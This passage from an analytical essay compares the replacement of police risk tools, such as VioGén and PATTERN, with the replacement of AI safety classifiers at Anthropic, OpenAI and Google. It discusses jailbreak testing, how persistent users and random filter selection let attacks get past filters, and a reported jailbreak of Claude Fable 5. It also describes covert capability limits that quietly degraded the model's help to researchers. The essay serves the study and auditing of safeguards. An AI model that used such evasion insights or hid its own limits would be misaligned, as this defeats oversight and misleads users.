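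The remedy is to add controls. For each killing or attempt, the analysts could draw several cases from the same month and risk level in which no serious attack followed. Someone should remove the outcome from the files before experts read them, because knowing that a woman died makes ordinary details look like warnings. The ministry should then test the revised form on cases not used to choose the new factors, including ordinary ones, to see how many more women it would flag.

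### Errors that accuracy figures can hide

American federal prisons use a score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Justice Department built under the First Step Act. Prisoners it rates as minimum or low risk can use credits from courses and work to leave prison sooner. The department released PATTERN in July 2019, revised it in January 2020 and introduced version 1.3 in 2022.

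The Act requires a yearly review, and the one published in December 2021 found mistakes in how the version then in use scored prisoners. NPR reported the next month that about 14,000 people had been placed in the wrong risk category. The review also found that the tool overestimated the general risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. The scoring mistakes might have lasted much longer without a fixed date for checking, but they still went uncorrected for nearly two years, which is why a yearly review is too slow to be the only check on a calculation.

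Frequent new versions also make evaluation harder. PATTERN predicts what people will do in the three years after release, so outcomes for the first prisoners released under version 1.3 were not complete until 2025. Until then, researchers could only apply the new formula to people released under older rules.

In the Netherlands, the justice inspectorate found errors in OxRec, a score that probation officers used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Researchers at Oxford had first fitted it to Swedish prison records. An error in such a formula can leave the usual measure of accuracy untouched. Suppose one formula is meant for prisoners and another for people on probation, and they differ only in a constant, −1 for the first and −2 for the second. The formula turns a total z into a probability:

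risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the software uses the prisoners' constant of −1 for people on probation, whose constant should be −2, their predicted risks will be too high. A man whose answers add up to 0.5 should have a total of −1.5 and a risk of 18%, but he gets −0.5 and 38%. The mistake raises the predicted risk of everyone on probation but keeps them in the same order, so the AUC for that group doesn't change. A calibration check would find the mistake once the outcomes came in. Running a few dozen invented cases through the live software every night, and comparing the results with scores worked out by hand, would find it sooner.

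### The withdrawal of VeriPol

Spain has already withdrawn one learned model from police work. VeriPol, which the National Police introduced in 2018, used the text of robbery reports to estimate whether they were made up. Quijano-Sánchez and Liberatore, who also worked on the VioGén follow-up study, were among its developers. They trained it on 1,122 reports, of which 588 were false, and reported an accuracy of 91%.

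That mix of reports made the model's flags look more reliable than they would be where false reports are rarer. If VeriPol correctly classified 91% of true reports and 91% of false ones, about 92% of its flags would be correct in the training data, but only 53% would be correct at a station where one report in ten was false.

The police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. According to Civio, the organisation that brought the BOSCO case, they did so because its results had no validity in court. Lawyers could have raised this problem before the launch six years earlier. This suggests that an agency should write down what a model is for and what would make it useless for that purpose, so that withdrawal doesn't depend on someone eventually asking whether the model is still useful.

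Withdrawing VeriPol was simple because officers could go back to judging reports themselves. VioGén's risk levels determine how often police contact some 107,000 women, so withdrawing the system would require a replacement.

### Thresholds for reversal

The following plan is for a learned model that has replaced VioGén's old score. It assumes about 11,000 new cases a quarter, 9,000 of them rated low. It also assumes that, in tests before launch, 5% of women rated low suffered new recorded violence within 90 days.

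| Indicator | When | Investigate if | Return to the old score if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases with known scores | Every night | Any score is wrong | The fault remains after one day |
| Share of "yes" and blank answers to each question | Monthly | A share moves 3 points from its value at launch | A faulty question has changed many women's levels |
| Share of first assessments at each level, by group and police force | Monthly | It leaves the range seen in shadow running | The cause is in the model and has lowered women's levels |
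| New violence within 90 days among women rated low | Quarterly | It exceeds 5.5% | It exceeds 6% and a check rules out a change in reporting |
| Victims missed by each instrument, by group | Every six months | The model misses more than the old score in any group | The evidence shows a loss of more than 3 points |
| Deaths and attempted killings | Each one, within 30 days | Always | The same fault in the model endangers other women |

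The limits for women rated low-risk are based on the number of cases. With 9,000 women and a true rate of 5%, the quarterly rate would exceed 5.5% by chance about once or twice in a hundred quarters, and would almost never exceed 6%. Each extra percentage point means 90 more women attacked in a quarter. An agency that finds this too many should choose a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

The more often an agency checks a model, the stricter its limits for raising an alarm need to be. If an indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. An agency that sets separate limits for investigating a change and for returning to the old model can look into small changes early without switching models back and forth.

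The comparison of missed victims will be somewhat unfair to the new model, because it leaves out attacks that the model's higher risk levels prevented. If the new model appears to do worse, the agency should therefore read the case files before reverting to the old one, unless the gap is large. The outcome figures also arrive late, since the 90-day follow-up for someone assessed at the end of March runs to the end of June. Until then, the agency has to rely on the nightly tests and the monthly counts.

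The agency may be able to repair a model that crosses a limit. If one question starts producing bad answers, the agency can correct it, test the new version on held-back cases and record the change. If the model fails for one group, the agency can use the old score's risk level as a minimum for that group during repairs. The agency should withdraw the model permanently if it has no advantage over the old score after a full year of outcomes, or if the agency can't find the cause of a serious failure.

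The model should be fully reviewed three months and one year after launch, then every year, and also whenever the form, the law or a linked database changes. One official should be responsible for the plan and have the authority to restore the old score the same day without asking a minister. This responsibility should come with the post, so that it continues after an election like the one that has left VioGén's next protocol to another government. Spanish law has required governance and audits for automated public decisions since 2015, but Eticas' *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022) points out that this applies only to fully automated ones. The ministry would therefore have to take on this duty voluntarily.

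Someone outside the ministry should receive the same figures. In November 2026, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén 2 (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). If the ministry published these records each quarter, nobody would have to order their release, and outsiders could check whether a fall in high ratings coincided with a software fault.

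An agency can return to the old score only if that score still works. The new form has to keep the old questions, and the software should keep calculating the old level for every case without showing it to officers. These levels also allow the comparison of victims missed by the old score and by the new model. Staff should practise switching back once a year on a copy of the system.

If the software restored every old level overnight when the model was withdrawn, some women would drop from high to low only because of a fault. Each woman should keep the higher of her two levels until an officer next reviews her case. Some faults, such as a broken link to court records that hides a man's past convictions, will affect both instruments. Officers would then need a short paper form and a rule that nobody's level goes down until the link works again.

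## Applying the same steps to an AI safety classifier

A safety classifier, or filter, scores each message and acts on those that score above a cut-off, much as VioGén does with complaints. On an AI chatbot, it may check the user's request, the model's reply or both, then block the exchange or pass it to a weaker model. The filter being replaced is usually a learned model already. Developers replace filters much more often than police replace risk assessment forms, and they mostly decide for themselves how much to test a new one first.

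### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, built its "constitutional classifiers" to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the reply as the chatbot produces it and can stop it partway.

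Sharma and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Claude refused 14% of these prompts without the filters and over 95% with the filters. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 chats sampled. Anthropic says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

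*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. It starts with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already calculates while writing its reply. The probe takes almost no extra compute, so it can check every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a larger filter that processes the request and the reply together. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger filter's. Unlike the mixing weight proposed for VioGén, this average involves no random draw, so the same exchange always gets the same score.

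The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions testers asked.

| Version | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Test attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and reply | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
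| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing is the clearest improvement. The fall in refusals is less certain, because the 87% drop reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two different measures. The earlier figure, 0.38%, was the increase in refusals over an unfiltered model in a small sample, while the final figure, 0.05%, is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. By the figures in the table, refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation, and the final version refuses more often than either intermediate version.

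The evidence on security is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Even if the final version were no harder to break than the last generation, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the testers' rewards and questions during the study.

In a shadow run from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic's new system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the larger filter. The run gave good figures for cost and refusals, but it could not show how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knows which unflagged requests were harmful.

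### OpenAI's safeguard models

OpenAI has published a different kind of replacement for the traditional filter, which learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy that the labellers followed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the written policy and the message as input, reason about how the policy applies, and then choose a label. Anyone can download the models, and a platform can change what they block by editing the policy, without retraining. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-written policies for products that teenagers use.

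OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results. In the first column, a model gets credit for a text only if it labels that text correctly under every policy in the test. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
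| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

A platform thinking of switching would need more than an F1 score, because an F1 of 80% can come from a filter that misses many harmful messages or from one that flags many harmless ones. OpenAI also warns that a filter trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a newer model that reasons from a policy.

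Reasoning also takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast filters first and sends the slower model only the messages they flag. It often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google has also added probes to live versions of its Gemini models.

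### The closing of Perspective

Perspective is a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit that runs it, said it was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after 31 December 2026, and that Google will not help customers move to another tool. Users on a support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, are discussing general language models as a substitute.

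The closure removes the old score. Customers never had a copy of the model, so they can't go back to it if the replacement disappoints them, or run the two side by side in January. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for researchers who used Perspective to measure toxicity in their studies. Google updated the model without version numbers, so two studies that cite "Perspective" may have used different versions of the model.

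A platform can still save a baseline before Perspective closes. It could take 100,000 past posts, store Perspective's score for each, and have people label a sample of them. Running later filters on the same posts would show which ones Perspective caught and a new filter misses, although the posts would gradually become less typical of what people write.

### One model, several changes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then changed its filters several times, which shows what a developer publishes when working quickly.

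| Change | What Anthropic reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions | The rate for each topic |
| New cybersecurity filter, late June | Blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms | How many more false alarms |
| Retrained biology filter, August | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model | The share of harmful requests missed |
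| New cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session | How much of the drop came from a looser policy |

Anthropic made the late June change under pressure. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter, had a US government body test the old and new safeguards, and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show whether the new filter misses anything the old one caught.

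The August change, by contrast, made the filter less restrictive. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the filter's constitution with advice from experts, retrained the filter, and verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The published 85% reduction in interventions can't show that the filter still catches such research, because a filter that blocked nothing would reduce interventions by 100%.

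The 60% figure for Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity filters combines a change in accuracy with a change in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one place that the filters block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that they intervene about 60% less often per session, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. A drop in interventions that comes from the new policy doesn't show that the filters have become more accurate. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could label one sample of messages under the new policy and run both the old and new filters on it.

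### Two filters on the same messages

Suppose a developer runs both filters together on a service that handles 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, are harmful. The old filter catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The new filter catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

The new filter is better on both measures. But if the two filters' errors are independent, it catches only 90% of the 800 messages that the old one caught, so switching loses 80 of those messages and gains 180 that the old one missed.

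| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters flag | 720 | 200 |
| Only the old filter flags | 80 | 99,790 |
| Only the new filter flags | 180 | 19,798 |
| Neither flags | 20 | 9,879,212 |

The developer could keep both filters and block anything that either one flags. That would catch 980 harmful messages (98%) and wrongly block about 120,000 harmless ones, six times as many as the new filter alone. For each additional harmful message caught, about 1,250 more harmless ones would be blocked. If each wrong block wastes a minute of someone's time, that is about 21 hours per additional catch. Losing that much time would be unreasonable to stop an insult but easily justified to stop instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

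Instead of blocking the 99,870 messages that only the old filter flags, about 1% of traffic, the developer could send them to a slower and more accurate model. If that model caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest, the service would catch 976 harmful messages a day and wrongly block about 22,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both already use a first stage that needs little compute and a more thorough second stage, so an old filter could serve as an extra trigger for the second. The developer should also test a lower cut-off on the new filter, which might catch the same harmful messages without the old filter.

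All of these results depend on how far the filters' errors overlap. If the new filter caught everything the old one did, switching would lose nothing and keeping both would add nothing to the 900 catches. If the old filter caught all 100 of the messages that the new one missed, switching would lose those 100 and keeping both would catch everything. The separate accuracy figures, 80% and 90%, are the same in every case. Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely filters' scores agreed, which is close to measuring overlap, and found less agreement between the probe and a larger filter than between two ordinary filters. That helps explain why combining the probe with a larger filter worked so well.

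### Topics, languages and dialects

An average over all traffic can hide a topic on which a filter is nearly always wrong. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their probe, which flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger filters did.

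The best-known evidence on dialect is from 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington found that hate-speech filters were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The filters had learned this from people who misread the dialect when labelling the training tweets. Constitutional classifiers learn from examples written by a language model, which removes that source of bias but could introduce the language model's own.

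Developers say little in their recent reports about whether such gaps remain. OpenAI tested its safeguard models in 14 languages, and at the highest reasoning effort the larger one answered 85% of exam questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. But OpenAI says these scores measure how the models perform as chatbots, not as filters. A model that is worse at Yoruba will probably misclassify more Yoruba messages, but the test can't show whether it would miss harmful messages or block harmless ones.

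Such gaps matter because a filter that is better overall can be worse for one group, as with police forms. In the two-filter example, suppose 5% of messages are in a minority language. The old filter has the same error rates for everyone, but the new one learned from few examples in that language.

| | Harmful caught, old | Harmful caught, new | Wrong flags, old | Wrong flags, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
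| Minority language | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| All other messages | 760 of 950 | 870 of 950 | 94,990 | 12,500 |
| Total | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 99,990 | 20,000 |

The overall rates are still 90% and 0.2%, but speakers of the minority language are wrongly blocked more often and protected less. An easy fix would be to keep the old filter for that language until the new one improves.

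### What carries over

The developer also has to start by defining what the filter should catch. Anthropic has published an example for cybersecurity that sorts requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, lower-risk uses, and benign uses such as fixing known bugs. Anthropic also acknowledges a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be more certain of catching dangerous ones.

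An auditor would have to decide whether a block inside that margin is an error. The system card for Fable 5.1, a safety report from Anthropic, defines false positives as uses that the filter is not intended to block. By that definition, a developer could reduce false positives by announcing a wider margin. Users care whether their request was harmless, so the auditor should count every harmless request that the filter blocks and report the deliberate blocks separately.

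The baseline and the audit by group carry over with few changes. Both filters should score the same messages, and the developer should count the catches lost and gained for each topic and language. The audit also has to test the whole service, because a test of the filter alone would miss faults in the surrounding software. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their first system, one apparent success came from such a fault, which let the software keep sending text to the user after the filter had flagged it.

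Records matter even more for filters than for police forms, because filters change often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that any score for Fable 5 can become outdated, since Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. A developer should store the version, the cut-off and the result for each flagged message, as far as its privacy rules allow. With a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, it also has to store the policy text, because editing one sentence of the policy can change thousands of decisions without changing the model file.

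A company that runs its own filter can easily reverse a change, because it can keep the old version loaded and switch back in minutes under limits it has set in advance. A company that rents its filter needs a contract that gives it the right to keep using the old version for some time. Perspective's customers evidently had no such right.

People also need to know that a filter has acted before they can challenge it. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden limits that reduced the quality of its help on requests about building advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation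 that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. This is a real drawback of disclosure, but a user who unknowingly gets a worse answer can't report the mistake, so the developer loses its best source of information about false positives.

### What is different about a filter

Some users work hard to defeat a filter, while people who report violence to the police rarely try to defeat the form. A catch rate measured on last month's messages may therefore fall as soon as the new filter goes live. The rate per message also overstates the protection against a persistent user. If a filter catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. With a 98% catch rate, the chance is 33%. Suspending accounts after repeated flags can reduce this risk, but the filter's accuracy figure doesn't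 include that effect.

Persistent users also make a lottery like the one proposed for VioGén a bad idea. If a chatbot chose a filter at random for each message, an attacker could resend a request until the weaker filter checked it. A developer who wants a random comparison should assign each account to one filter and leave out the most dangerous topics.

Shadow running is much easier for filters and raises fewer ethical problems. VioGén would need years of cases to compare two risk levels, whereas a large chatbot service can compare refusal rates within hours. Police protection may also prevent the violence that would have shown whether a risk assessment was right, but a reviewer can still read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmful. If the shadow filter flags something dangerous that the old one let through, the developer should have someone look at it straight away.

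The quick labels catch wrong blocks much better than misses. Reviewers can read a sample of flagged messages in an afternoon and see how many were harmless. But in the two-filter example, only about one in 494,000 messages that neither filter flags is harmful, so someone reading 1,000 of them a day would need more than a year, on average, to find one. Users who get forbidden help also have no reason to report it, whereas a woman who is attacked again may go back to the police. Developers therefore have to estimate misses with planted attacks, and those estimates cover only the attacks that testers have thought of.

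The harm from each type of error differs too. A wrong block is usually minor, particularly if another model answers. On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, and the combined score was 93% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Repeated blocks are a bigger burden, for instance on a doctor who can't use the best model for clinical work. A miss is also minor for most kinds of content, but a single miss on biological weapons could contribute to many deaths. The developer could not foresee such a miss by counting routine errors.

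Finally, a developer can switch off the whole service, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although this hurt both the company and its customers. Spanish police can't stop assessing women while they repair a form.

### Audit duties that already exist

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing law to a staged regime for platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must also assess risks each year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new filter could qualify, but this isn't explicit in the Act.

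The Act also requires these companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by official language. That is a partial audit by group, although it leaves out dialects and languages, such as Arabic, that aren't official in the EU. A platform that removes a user's post must give reasons, and it can't use software alone to decide the user's complaint. These rules cover services that store or publish users' content, so they may not apply to a filter on private chatbot conversations.

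The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include safety filters. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't prescribe steps for replacing a filter.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. A yearly audit suits a company's general procedures better than individual filters. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in the months after its release, so an annual auditor would mostly examine versions that were no longer in use. The auditor could still check whether the company had compared each new filter with the one it replaced and kept the results.

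### Binding stages, lighter rules or speed

The best argument for making the stages binding is that developers have more reason to fix wrong blocks than misses. Customers complain about wrong blocks and may leave, while misses are mostly invisible and harm other people. Anthropic's announcements fit this pattern. Their headline figures of 87%, 85% and 60% all describe fewer refusals or interventions, and the August announcement gives no rate of missed harm. A rule could require that rate, from a test that outsiders check, before a developer loosens a filter on weapons. The delay would be tolerable, since the company already ran a month of shadow tests voluntarily and could keep the old filter in place meanwhile.

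Compulsory stages would be much harder to justify for filters in general. Most deal with spam, insults or adult content, where mistakes are small and easy to reverse. Delay also does harm when the new filter is better. In the two-filter example, the old filter misses 100 more harmful messages and wrongly blocks 80,000 more messages each day, so a compulsory 30-day wait would add 3,000 misses and 2.4 million wrong blocks. If every change needed approval, developers would release small corrections in batches, which would be harder to evaluate. A small forum leaving Perspective could not afford an outside audit. For such filters, it would be enough to publish error rates by language, keep the previous version and give users a way to appeal.

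The argument for deploying the new filter quickly is strongest when the old one is failing. Suppose people learn a technique that cuts the old filter's catch rate from 80% to 30%. The new filter would now catch 600 more harmful messages a day, so a 30-day shadow run would let through 18,000 messages that it could have stopped. The developer can avoid most of the risk by adding the new filter immediately and keeping the old one running beside it. Together they would catch 93% of harmful messages, including everything the old filter catches now. The developer could run the audit while both filters were working, then retire the old one if the audit showed that it contributed little.

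Rules could therefore depend on whether a change tightens or loosens a filter and on the worst harm a miss could do. A developer could tighten any filter immediately and review the effects within 30 days. Before loosening one that guards against mass harm, it would have to run both filters on the same messages, count the lost catches (harmful messages that only the old filter flags) by topic and language, and let an outside body test the result. This resembles allowing only upward changes to risk scores, which would be safest for VioGén. Anthropic came fairly close to following these rules. It tightened the cybersecurity filter in less than three weeks and spent about two months narrowing the biology filter, but it did not publish the lost catches.

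Tightening a filter would need a limit as well, because a developer could call every broad block an emergency and never review it. Fable 5's block on almost all biology questions lasted from 9 June to 7 August and affected people asking about their own symptoms and lab results. An emergency filter could expire after 60 days unless the developer published its wrong blocks by topic and explained why it still needed the filter.
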